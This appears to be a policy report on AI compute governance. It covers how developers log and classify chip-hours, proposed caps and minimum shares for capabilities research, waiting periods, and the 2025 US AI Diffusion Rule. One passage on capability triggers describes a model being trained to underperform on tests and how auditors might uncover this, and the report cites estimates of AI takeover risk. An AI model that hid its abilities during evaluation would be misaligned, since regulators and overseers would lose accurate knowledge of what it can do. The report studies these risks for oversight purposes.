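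Because a chip usually serves many requests at once, the developer also needs a rule for dividing each hour among them. Suppose customers and research agents share a chip. The agents receive 25 percent of the tokens, but their long histories fill 60 percent of the memory. Dividing the hour by tokens assigns them 15 minutes, while dividing it by memory assigns them 36. The developer's report should state which rule it used, or the developer could avoid the problem by running its agents on separate chips.

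### From the log to the published categories

In the second step, the company converts the hours to a common unit, separates capabilities research from everything else, and estimates idle time. Dean and Larsen would have AI classify most jobs and people check some of them. Anthropic has tried something similar for its index of research automation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic drew about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and grouped them into a tree of 542 entries. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. A declaration would need the same kind of sorting every fortnight, and the developer's own model would again be judging the developer's work.

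Human reviewers can concentrate on the largest jobs. One of the six entries in the sample log, a training job of 96,000 hours on GB200s, accounts for 88 percent of the GPU-hours. At the conversion ratio of 2.5 in the previous section, that job comes to 240,000 H100-equivalent hours.

The published categories differ from those in the log. Monitoring, for example, appears as safeguard classifiers, the models that check for misuse. In Dean and Larsen's example disclosure, the 66 percent for capabilities consists of 64 percent for research and 2 percent for customer traffic whose outputs the developer later trains on, directly or after paraphrasing them. A caption in the blog version of the proposal includes this 2 percent in the 19 percent for serving customers, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is counted separately. In a second version of the disclosure, Dean and Larsen cut the capabilities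 share to 20 percent to show the effect of pacing.

The table below shows the invented developer's ledger, in millions of H100-equivalent hours available over 14 days. The bottom row comes from Dean and Larsen's example, but the split between research jobs and internal inference is an assumption. Some sums differ by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Category in the log | Capabilities | Other research | Customer serving | Safeguard classifiers | Idle | Total |
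|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | 150.0 | 8.0 | – | – | – | 158.0 |
| Internal inference | 65.0 | 5.4 | – | – | – | 70.5 |
| Customer serving | 6.7 | – | 63.8 | – | – | 70.6 |
| Monitoring | – | – | – | 13.4 | – | 13.4 |
| Idle | – | – | – | – | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| **Total** | **221.8** | **13.4** | **63.8** | **13.4** | **23.5** | **336.0** |
| **Share** | **66%** | **4%** | **19%** | **4%** | **7%** | **100%** |

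The company logs internal inference separately but includes it in the two research categories when it publishes. In this ledger, internal inference uses 70.5 million chip-hours, about as many as customer serving, but a reader of the published shares couldn't tell whether agents and other internal uses of models took 1 percent of the fleet or 40 percent. The developer could publish the figure as a separate line with little extra work, since it is already in the log. The published categories also have no obvious place for internal inference outside research, such as a lawyer's use of the model to review contracts.

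A developer needs to measure idle time separately, because subtracting logged hours from the total would count any unexplained hours as idle. In the first worked example, subtraction would add the 12.5 million unexplained chip-hours to the 23.5 million that were actually idle. The developer would then declare 36 million idle chip-hours, or 10.7 percent of the fleet, and no unexplained remainder.

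Customer traffic that is later used for training creates a timing problem. A developer may serve a request in March and train on the conversation in June, after publishing its March figures. It could correct the old report, which might reveal that it broke a limit months ago. It could count all traffic that it is free to train on as capabilities from the start, which would overstate the total. Or it could add the original serving hours to the period in which it trains on the conversation. This would leave published reports unchanged, but the developer would have to record which conversations went into each dataset. The AI Futures Project proposes that developers agree not to train on customer data.

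### Jobs that fit more than one category

Dean and Larsen count a job as capabilities research if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. They concede they have no precise definition. They think the exact line matters little, as long as a company can't use compute outside the category to make large gains in capabilities.

**Reinforcement-learning rollouts.** A rollout is a model's attempt at a training task, and the computation resembles answering a customer's request. Suppose a training run uses 30,000 chips for ten days, 20,000 to generate rollouts and 10,000 to adjust the weights. The log would show 4.8 million chip-hours of internal inference and 2.4 million of research. All 7.2 million belong under capabilities, because the rollouts exist only to train the model. This includes failed attempts, which are also used in training.

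**Evaluations.** A developer may run the same test to find out whether a finished model can help build a weapon or to choose between two training recipes. Only the second is capabilities research. In the sample log, a research job of 12,400 GPU-hours runs an evaluation script on reinforcement-learning environments, and its purpose isn't clear from the file names alone. The decision that the result informs is a better guide, so the job's owner could be required to name it in the log.

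**Safety work that improves capabilities.** Research on making a model follow instructions reliably also makes it a more useful research assistant. To discourage developers from using compute set aside for safety to do capabilities research, the AI Futures Project proposes that they publish the results and, with approved exceptions, the code of everything they run on it. A developer that did capabilities research there would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. However, developers might then keep their best production code out of safety experiments for fear of leaking it, and so learn less about their real systems. The group would start with a small share of compute, such as 5 percent, so that even using all of it for capabilities would do little harm.

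A low share for safety doesn't show that a developer neglects safety research. According to IT之家, Anthropic points out that such research usually needs much less compute than frontier training. In the illustrative disclosure, other research takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that go to research, or 5.9 percent, which is nearly the same as Anthropic's estimate.

**Coding agents used for products and research.** An engineer might have an agent fix a billing page in the morning and speed up training code in the afternoon, under the same API key. A classifier can use the transcripts to sort this work session by session, but some sessions serve both purposes. For example, code that speeds up responses to customers also makes research agents cheaper to run. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes that narrowly defined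 product development can stay outside the capabilities total, but would drop that exemption if it proved too hard to judge.

**Traffic under zero data retention.** When a customer's terms require zero data retention, the log records the account, model, time, token count and chip-hours used, but no text, so the developer has to class the requests by who the customer is. If 40 percent of the invented developer's customer serving were on such terms, the classification of 25.5 million chip-hours, or 7.6 percent of the fleet, would rest on account records alone. This leaves room for deliberate relabelling, which a later section covers. Zero retention does rule out later training on the conversations, if the developer keeps to its contract. Internal inference can also be logged without a transcript. A developer's own research staff mostly lack the privacy interest that customers have in such terms,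 so a strict rule could count this inference as capabilities research.

### Three conventions for mixed jobs

A regulator could class a mixed job by its main purpose, divide its hours in proportion to each purpose, or count all of it as capabilities research whenever there is doubt. Official statistics on research spending already use the first two methods. The OECD's Frascati Manual, which sets the rules for those statistics, separates research from other product work by primary objective and counts researchers in full-time equivalents, based on the share of their time spent on research.

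Westover and Sheffield choose the third. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than leave useful capabilities work out of the total. Their definition has to meet three conditions: restricting the work it covers must substantially slow AI progress, even when companies reframe their work to avoid the label, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to apply it. They note that counting everything an AI company does would meet all three. They accept a more complicated definition so that companies can put their remaining compute into safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do.

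To compare the conventions, suppose that 30 million of the 221.8 million chip-hours under capabilities in the ledger are mixed.

| Mixed work | Chip-hours (millions) | Estimated share for capabilities | Main purpose | Proportional split | Doubtful jobs count in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | 8.0 | 40% | 0 | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Evaluations | 6.0 | 30% | 0 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| Safety experiments | 16.0 | 45% | 0 | 7.2 | 16.0 |
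| **Total counted** | **30.0** | | **0** | **12.2** | **30.0** |
| **Declared capabilities share** | | | **57.1%** | **60.7%** | **66.0%** |

The declared share for the same fortnight can be anywhere from 57 to 66 percent, depending on how the mixed jobs are counted. This difference matters more when the cap is lower. Under the 15 percent cap mentioned earlier, the developer would have 50.4 million chip-hours for capabilities research, and the mixed jobs would use three fifths of that if they counted in full.

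The main-purpose rule is easy to explain, but a small change in an estimate near 50 percent can move a whole job into or out of the total. If the estimate for the safety experiments rose from 45 to 55 percent, all 16 million hours would count and the declared share would rise from 57.1 to 61.8 percent. A developer could also keep a research job out of the total by combining it with a slightly larger job of another kind. A proportional split has no such threshold, but someone has to supply the percentages, and an outsider has little basis for judging whether 45 or 60 percent is right. Counting doubtful jobs in full avoids both problems. However, it mostly burdens safety research, since a developer near its limit would have a reason to cancel safety experiments that might also improve its models.

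Counting doubtful jobs in full is the best default, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the records. A proportional split makes sense where the log supplies the proportions, such as when one account's sessions divide clearly between product work and research. The choice hardly matters for very small jobs. Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use little compute as negligible, which also spares the developer from arguing over thousands of minor entries. The exemption would have to apply to a project's total compute, or a developer could qualify by splitting one large experiment into many small ones.

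### What the published report contains

The report that Dean and Larsen propose would state the shares and explain how the company estimated them and how the auditor checked the estimate. It would list possible mistakes and discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve, estimate the error rate, and give the chip-conversion ratios. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects from outside capabilities research, with larger projects more likely to be chosen.

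The sample covers the categories in which a wrong label would help the developer. If a tenth of the compute for those projects were really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96 percent of the time. Readers would still have to recognise it from the description, which the developer writes.

Lifland considers publication desirable but less necessary than the audited records. A developer might reasonably object to publishing every two weeks, since competitors could infer from a sudden rise in the capabilities share that it had started a large training run. Delaying publication while giving the auditor immediate access would reduce that problem. Publication also helps put pressure on the company from inside. Dean and Larsen expect chief executives and boards to check the figures themselves because they would worry about signing a false statement,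 but warn that executives could still lie or that staff could conspire without the leadership's knowledge.

### Whether any law requires a declaration

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act, as enacted, requires a developer to declare how it divides its compute. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models and notify the state of serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the law as leaving companies to design their own risk practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The report lists AI that fully automates its own research among the problems California has yet to address.

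The EU's AI Act comes closer, but it applies to one model at a time. Developers of general-purpose models must document how much computation and time training took, and tell the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act's recitals include generating synthetic data in the training total, much as Dean and Larsen do. The documentation leaves out experiments that never contribute to a released model and the agents that run them. The revoked US order of 2023 also required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters, but not how they divided that power among uses.

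Financial reports are another partial record. US accounting rules require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but the figure is in dollars and combines spending on salaries and chips.

Dean and Larsen would therefore start by having companies publish their compute disclosures voluntarily, as part of their SB 53 frameworks. The law forbids materially false statements about whether a company follows its own framework, so a false disclosure could carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than the invented developer would spend running its fleet for an hour at $2 per chip-hour. Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to move as soon as possible into financial filings, or into a regulation with penalties large enough to deter false reports.

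## Setting the limit: caps, minimum shares and reporting thresholds

The declaration gives a regulator a figure to limit, such as the share of compute spent on capabilities research, which is 66 percent in the illustrative fleet. The regulator then has to decide how large that share may be. No regulator has set such a limit, so the figures in this section are proposals, and the delays that supporters expect from them are estimates from models.

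### The main proposals

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project suggested two minimum shares for US developers. Each company would use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. Serving customers lets a company earn revenue from chips that it is no longer allowed to use for research. The publication rule spares the regulator from deciding which research is really about safety. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

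Dean and Larsen put the limit on research itself. In their paced example, capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 percent of the fleet, and about 70 percent of the freed compute goes to customers. The table applies both proposals to the invented developer, in millions of H100-equivalent hours available over 14 days. Some column totals differ from 336.0 by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Use | No limit | Capabilities at 20% | 70% and 25% minimums |
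|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 221.8 | 67.2 | 16.8 |
| Customer serving | 63.8 | 171.4 | 235.2 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 13.4 | 37.0 | – |
| Other research | 13.4 | 37.0 | 84.0 |
| Idle | 23.5 | 23.5 | – |

The two minimums leave little room for idle chips. The invented developer's chips are idle 7 percent of the time, so meeting both minimums would take 102 percent of its fleet. A regulator could apply the shares only to compute in use, which is 312.5 million chip-hours. The developer would then have to use at least 218.7 million for customers and could use up to 15.6 million for capabilities research. But every chip-hour it declared idle would lower both minimums, so the auditor would have to check idle time as carefully as research.

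The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent superintelligence until they know how to build it safely, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, allow runs above 10²² only under monitoring, and require states to keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in monitored facilities. At 40 percent utilisation, the invented developer's whole fleet would reach the 10²⁴ limit in about 42 minutes, while a cluster of 16 H100s would take about five years. The treaty would also prohibit dangerous AI research outright instead of limiting its share of compute. Dean and Larsen hope governments will use the extra year that a cap might provide to adopt this treaty or a similar plan.

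### A share or an absolute amount

A cap set as a share of a developer's compute grows with its fleet. If the hypothetical developer doubles its fleet to two million H100-equivalents, a 15 percent cap rises from 50.4 million to 100.8 million chip-hours a fortnight, which is 30 percent of the original fleet's capacity.

*AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026), which describes a variant of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, reports that the original model has compute growing by about 180 percent a year. At that rate, the developer's fleet would double in about eight months. After about 17 months, 15 percent of the fleet would equal the 221.8 million chip-hours that the developer now spends on capabilities research without a cap.

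An absolute cap of 50.4 million chip-hours would hold research compute steady, although better algorithms would still let the developer do more with it. It would also let smaller companies catch up with the leader in research compute, whereas a cap set as a percentage of total compute would preserve the leader's advantage. A rival with 150,000 H100-equivalents could use its entire fleet for research and only just reach the absolute cap, but a 15 percent cap would limit its research to 22,500 of them.

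A company could also game each type of limit in a different way. Under an absolute cap, it could double its allowance by splitting in two. Under a share-based limit, it could buy old hardware equivalent to 200,000 H100s, use all of it to serve customers, and gain about 10 million chip-hours of permitted research. A regulator could block both by applying whichever limit is lower and by counting companies under common control as one.

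The AI Futures Project also lists taxes and subsidies as options. If a chip-hour costs $2 to run, a $2 tax on each chip-hour used for research would double its price. The regulator would know the price but not how much research developers would do at that price, and a developer that expects a large payoff from being first might pay the tax rather than cut its research.

### A cap on research or a minimum for customers

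A minimum share of compute for serving customers is easier to audit than a cap on research. The auditor has to confirm that customers received the inference, but doesn't have to separate capabilities research from everything else a company does. The AI Futures Project thinks either a serving minimum or a safety minimum would slow AI development on its own if it were high enough. It recommends both minimums as a balance between feasibility and safety.

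Raising the serving minimum to 100 percent would amount to a pause, because the developer couldn't use any spare chips that customers left idle. The group sees this as a stopgap that the US government could impose with very little preparation, until it has rules that allow training to resume. People could still make inference more efficient, but no company could train a frontier model.

The drawback of a minimum share for customers is that they may not want enough compute to meet it. Suppose the invented developer's customers want 120 million chip-hours a fortnight, nearly twice what they use now. To make that 70 percent of the compute in use, the developer would have to switch off almost half its fleet. It could instead cut prices to attract more demand, which would spread the benefits of AI more widely but also make it cheaper for competitors to train on its models' outputs. A 15 percent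 cap on capabilities research would let the developer use the remaining chips for safety research, monitoring or anything else that doesn't advance capabilities.

A cap, however, depends on how the developer classifies each job. A developer that labels capabilities research as safety research can stay under a cap but would still fall short of a serving minimum. A regulator would therefore gain something from setting both, even if the minimum were well below 70 percent. A developer that disguised research as customer serving would evade both.

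### Limiting only the research agents

If a regulator limited only the inference that research agents run, a developer could move the same chips to experiments. A regulator might prefer this limit because the agents are new, while people have been running large experiments for years.

In the ledger from the previous section, capabilities research uses 150.0 million chip-hours for research jobs and 65.0 million for internal inference. Suppose agents account for all of that inference, and a rule limits them to 5 percent of the fleet's chip-hours, or 16.8 million. The developer can move the other 48.2 million to research jobs, which grow by about a third, and its total for capabilities research doesn't change.

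This wouldn't require many agents. An agent can start an experiment of 50,000 chip-hours as easily as one of 5,000, and a simple script can try thousands of settings without a language model choosing them. An agent that used to reason at length about which of ten ideas to test could test all ten. OpenAI's figures from August suggest that researchers find such uses within days. Most of the chips freed by restrictions on one class of models moved to other models that month.

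A cap on all capabilities research avoids this because it counts agents and experiments together, and the developer can still choose the mix. If a regulator worries mainly about research that no person supervises, it could add a smaller cap on agents within the overall cap.

### How much a cap would slow AI research

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The AI Futures Project makes such projections with its AI Futures Model, which simulates a feedback loop. In this loop, AI systems do more of the coding and more of the deciding about which experiments to run, which speeds up research and leads to better AI systems. A cap weakens the loop because the developer can run fewer experiments and agents.

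A much simpler formula gives a sense of the size of the effect. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes it from a model by Ryan Greenblatt:

**software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45**

Labour includes both people and AI agents. If labour stays the same and compute halves, progress slows to 0.5^0.45, or 73 percent, of its former speed. But agents run on compute too. If agents did all the labour and their number fell in proportion to the compute for experiments, the exponents would add up to 1 and halving compute would halve the speed. The table shows both cases for a developer that now spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research.

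| Share for capabilities research | Speed if labour is unaffected | Speed if agents do all the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 58% | 30% |
| 15% | 51% | 23% |
| 10% | 43% | 15% |
| 5% | 31% | 8% |

Dean and Larsen's delay of about a year falls between the delays that these two speeds imply. The AI Futures Project's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks was July 2027, according to ronbodkin. That is six months of full-speed progress from January 2027. At 51 percent speed, the same progress would take nearly 12 months, a delay of just under six months. At 23 percent, it would take about 26 months, a delay of about 20 months. This rough calculation leaves out the growth of the fleet, which would shorten both delays.

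The delay from a cap depends more on the starting forecast than on the formula. In ronbodkin's variant, AI systems are slow to learn which experimental results will hold up in real use, and the date without a cap moves to February 2029. At 51 percent speed, the 25 months of progress leading up to that date would take about four years, so the same cap would gain about two years instead of just under six months. Much of the added time would come before AI systems could run research on their own.

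The August minimums would slow research more, but by less than the figure in the 5 percent row. The AI Futures Project assumed that the published safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the fleet would, making the effective share 10 percent.

Tadepalli's analysis is evidence against the argument, made by sceptics of a cap, that research is limited by good ideas rather than chips. METR attributed about 80 percent of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Tadepalli reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy them more compute to test their extra ideas. Accounting for this lowers AI's share to less than half, which makes research compute a better target for regulation. However, the result comes from a model of how the inputs combine, and nobody has tested it by taking compute away from a frontier developer for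 months.

### Limits that depend on capability

A cap could apply from a fixed date or only after models reach a certain level of capability. Lifland calls a limit unconditional if it stays the same whatever happens, as a 10 percent cap throughout the period of rapid progress would. A conditional limit depends on a risk assessment or a capability threshold, so a company might face it one week and not the next.

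IFP proposes a conditional version. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company passed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff to serving customers, new applications, safety research or work that makes society more resilient. IFP gives no percentages. It hopes that thresholds will help people with different forecasts agree, since someone who doubts that AI research will accelerate would expect the restriction never to apply. It also points out that under such a rule AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

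The AI Futures Project's proposed milestone for strict limits is Automated Coder, the point at which companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. In August, team members' median forecasts for it ranged from 2027 to 2030. They disagreed about whether to impose strict limits before then, but all supported trying moderate ones immediately. They recommended starting with a safety minimum of 5 to 20 percent. One reason not to wait is that AI may have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees it has reached this one.

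A trigger also requires a measurement that developers can't easily manipulate. The group suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, with some private tests added. A developer could train its model to do badly on these tests. To check for this, auditors could train the model further on AI research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. They could also have AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it trained the model to underperform. Pretraining loss, another possible measure, misses gains from reinforcement learning, but it is available early, and Kaplan notes that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

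In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), sets out five principles for a US law. One is that the government should block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) prefers a compute cap but agrees that the government should be able to block models, despite the disputes this would cause.

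The AI Futures Project would ideally cap risk itself. In its example, outside assessors estimate that full-speed development carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to about 40 percent. With three frontier companies, that would allow each one a risk of roughly 1 percent a month. US aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Assessors can't yet produce monthly figures that would justify stopping a company, and METR's existing risk report for AI developers contains no such numerical estimates. A fixed compute cap doesn't require them, so it could take effect sooner and be tightened at agreed milestones.

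### Waiting periods

A waiting period restricts which models do the research, not how much compute the research uses. Anthropic will try one. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the essay in which Amodei promises that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that safety and security work can go ahead. Amodei proposes that the law set an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. In August, the AI Futures Project had suggested nine months.

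Under a 90-day wait, agents always use a model at least 90 days old. While models improve slowly, the old model is nearly as good as the newest one, so the rule barely slows research. But if research accelerates until 90 days brings as much progress as a year does now, the agents' model will be a year behind by today's standards. The rule therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, whereas a constant cap has more of its effect earlier.

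Lifland estimates how much the rule would delay two milestones if it applied from January 2027 or throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures are medians of wide distributions.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

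Häggström, who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calculates that a 14-day wait for each of six more model generations would gain 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. Lifland's estimate is much lower because researchers can keep working with the previous model.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei calls this "very substantial", because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, however, it delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because Anthropic may lose six weeks relative to its competitors while its researchers keep finding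 improvements that they can apply when training starts.

A waiting period also needs a precise starting point. Amodei's proposed law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements. Lifland's figures for the 60-to-90-day rule rest on the generous assumption that it covers every incremental improvement. A developer might also keep training one model for months and use intermediate versions for research before the waiting period starts. To prevent this, the law would have to apply the wait to every saved version of a model.

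In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (posting as elifland and romeo, 2026) judge compute caps to be about as good as waiting periods, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period has more effect later. They think the two are close enough that supporters should push for whichever is politically easier. Enforcing either requires a full account of the company's chips.

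### Averaging periods and stockpiles

The period over which a regulator measures a cap can matter as much as the percentage. For the invented developer, 15 percent of compute equals the whole fleet for about two days over a fortnight, or almost 55 days over a year. With an annual average, the developer could keep spending 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research for nearly 12 weeks and comply by doing none for the other 40. If AI were improving fast enough, the research done in those 12 weeks might be what the cap was meant to slow.

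The difference is clear for large training runs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, more than the 50.4 million that a 15 percent cap allows in a fortnight. Under a fortnightly cap, the developer could still do the run over 19 days on 150,000 H100-equivalents, if it did no other capabilities research in that time. Under an annual average, it could use the whole fleet and finish in three days. A short period is better, perhaps with developers allowed to carry over a tenth of one fortnight's allowance so that a delayed job doesn't cause a violation.

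Developers can also do research before a cap begins. The AI Futures Project counts stockpiled data among the biggest weaknesses of even a complete pause. Suppose a law passes 12 weeks before its cap takes effect, and in each of those six fortnights the invented developer uses 50 million of its research chip-hours to generate training data it doesn't need yet. When the cap starts, it has data that took 300 million chip-hours to generate, about as much compute as the cap allows for all capabilities research in the next 12 weeks. It can then use its allowance for training.

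A regulator could count those chip-hours in the period when the developer first trains on the data, as with stored customer conversations. This would only work if companies had to keep job logs before the cap began. It also wouldn't cover algorithms discovered before then, because there is no sensible way to count them against the cap.

The end of a cap creates a similar problem. If a developer goes back from spending 15 percent of its compute on research to spending 66 percent, its research compute more than quadruples. This could happen within days because the chips are already running. The AI Futures Project warns that a large stock of such chips could build up during a long international agreement and lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. An agreement with an expiry date should therefore raise the cap in steps.

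### Who has to report

A reporting threshold keeps small companies and universities out of the system. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* supports thresholds based on training compute for this reason, but recommends them as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny. California's SB 53 places its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. Parekh reports that Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

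A research cap needs a reporting threshold based on the size of a company's fleet, because a company can do a lot of research without any single large run. The threshold has to be well below the research compute that the cap allows the largest developers. Under a 15 percent cap, the invented developer could use 150,000 H100-equivalents for capabilities research. If only companies with more than 100,000 had to report, a competitor with 99,000 could use them all for research without reporting anything, two thirds as many as the invented developer could use. With a threshold of 10,000, an exempt company could use at most 7 percent as many as the invented developer.

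The cap could apply from a higher threshold, such as 50,000. Companies between the two thresholds would file declarations, which would show the regulator which of them were growing, but they could divide their compute as they liked. A reporting threshold of 10,000 would capture more companies each year as fleets grow. Raising it to keep their number steady would be risky because, as LawAI notes, better algorithms could greatly reduce the compute needed for an advanced model. A fleet too small to matter today could therefore become dangerous.

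### Objections to capping research compute

The AI Futures Project concedes that a constant share gains most of its time while models are weak. It says developers could use that time to improve their security before they have the models a foreign government would most want to steal, and regulators could learn to run the system while mistakes do less harm. A plan to wait for a later milestone might also be abandoned if the government changed its mind. A schedule that tightens the cap would answer the objection more directly. If compute grows by 180 percent a year, the share has to halve every eight months to keep research compute constant, and it would have to fall faster than that to reduce research compute.

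A cap in one country could also help its rivals. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, because much of China's progress comes from American models and algorithms. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026) that the US can slow down without losing its lead. In Parrack's view, the real US advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, which amounts to a lead of several years, and a cap on research would leave that advantage intact. The US could use those chips across its economy, and it could lift the cap if China came too close.

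The weak point in this argument is how each country divides its compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers the possibility that China pools its chips and the US can't. Suppose China has one unit of compute and the US has nine, split equally among five companies. Under a 15 percent cap, each US company could use 0.27 units for capabilities research. A single Chinese project that used 66 percent of the country's compute would have 0.66 units, about two and a half times as much. The five US companies together would have twice as much as China, but would duplicate one another's work unless they shared results. The cap would have to be about 37 percent before any one of them could match the Chinese project. A strict cap in the US alone is therefore hard to sustain unless China is slow to pool its chips. Lifland accepts that reducing the risk to a very low level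 would take many years, far longer than the US lead, and would probably need an international agreement.

A cap could also hurt safety research, especially if the regulator counts every mixed experiment as capabilities research. Supporters reply that a cap frees compute for safety. In the 20 percent example, research outside capabilities grows from 13.4 million to 37.0 million chip-hours. But a developer could use all of the freed compute to serve customers, so the AI Futures Project adds a minimum for safety research.

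The extra compute for safety research could come from serving customers instead of from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its compute among these three uses. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent or, under more optimistic assumptions, from 25 to 14 percent. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research lowers the chance by at most one more percentage point. If that is right, a safety minimum would provide nearly all the benefit and a research cap would add very little. However, the model limits how long the regulator may delay any capability, so it doesn't test the long delays that many supporters of a cap want. Its percentages also depend on an assumed link between safety compute and risk.

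The most basic objection to a cap is that compute is a poor measure of danger. A company that monitors its agents closely may be safer using 30 percent of its compute for internal research than a careless one using 10 percent, yet a 15 percent cap would restrict only the careful company. Amodei argues that the risks depend heavily on developers' choices, such as how carefully they train a model and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. That favours rules about safeguards and risk, but such rules rely on assessors' judgement, and the AI Futures Project expects companies to press assessors for favourable findings. An assessor's bias would also be harder to prove than a breach of the cap. Compute is a better guide to how fast a developer can improve its models than to how dangerous they are, so a cap can gain time for safety work but can't ensure that developers do it.

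## Limits by country: the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

No government has capped the compute that a company uses for research, but the United States once wrote detailed limits on how many AI chips most other countries could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs US export controls, published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden administration. The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, stated the limits in TPP, the US measure of a chip's peak arithmetic, and specified who would count the chips and what they would report. The Trump administration dropped the rule two days before most companies had to comply, so it shows how a government might ration compute but not how well the rationing would have worked.

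### Three groups of countries

The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Buyers in 18 allied countries, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, generally needed no licence if their parent company was also based in an allied country or the US. They only had to certify that they wouldn't pass the chips on or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models.

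The Bureau kept its existing policy of refusing nearly all applications for Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia and Iran. Every other country got a national allowance. *Trump Rescinds Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, Huawei Chip Exports Crackdown Remains* (Crouse, 2025) lists India, Switzerland and Mexico among them. The allied list also left out 17 of the European Union's 27 members.

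### The national allowance

Each of these countries could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the allowance equals about 49,900 H100s. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounds this to 50,000. A government could double its country's allowance by giving the US suitable security assurances.

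The allowance covered all three years together. The regulation, archived in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), counts licences cumulatively from 2025 and excludes chips exported before then. One passage in the Bureau's explanation instead describes adding up licences "in a given calendar year", which would have allowed three times as many chips.

The Bureau would normally approve applications until a country had used up its allowance, and then refuse the rest. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and licences generally lasted a year, which made it harder to reserve a share without a real sale. But the allowance itself did not stop one company from using all of it.

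Chips stopped counting toward the limit when they broke, or when their owner lost or resold them. This is reasonable for broken chips, but an owner that secretly sold chips to a smuggler and reported them lost would have been able to replace them without exceeding the limit.

Like any limit in TPP, the allowance also permitted different amounts of useful capacity depending on the chip. A country could have used it for 49,900 H100s or about 13,200 GB300s. By Li's inference index, the GB300s would have had more than six times as much capacity for running agents as the H100s. Nvidia's H20 didn't meet the rule's definition of an advanced chip, so it wouldn't have counted toward the allowance.

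### Small orders and approved data centres

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Exporters had to ship directly to the buyer, send the Bureau the buyer's certificate, and give advance notice of shipments above about 200 H100s. The limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer couldn't multiply it by setting up subsidiaries.

These orders wouldn't have reduced the national allowance, because the Bureau counted only licensed chips. Ten unrelated companies buying the maximum for three years could have imported 807 million TPP, slightly more than the allowance.

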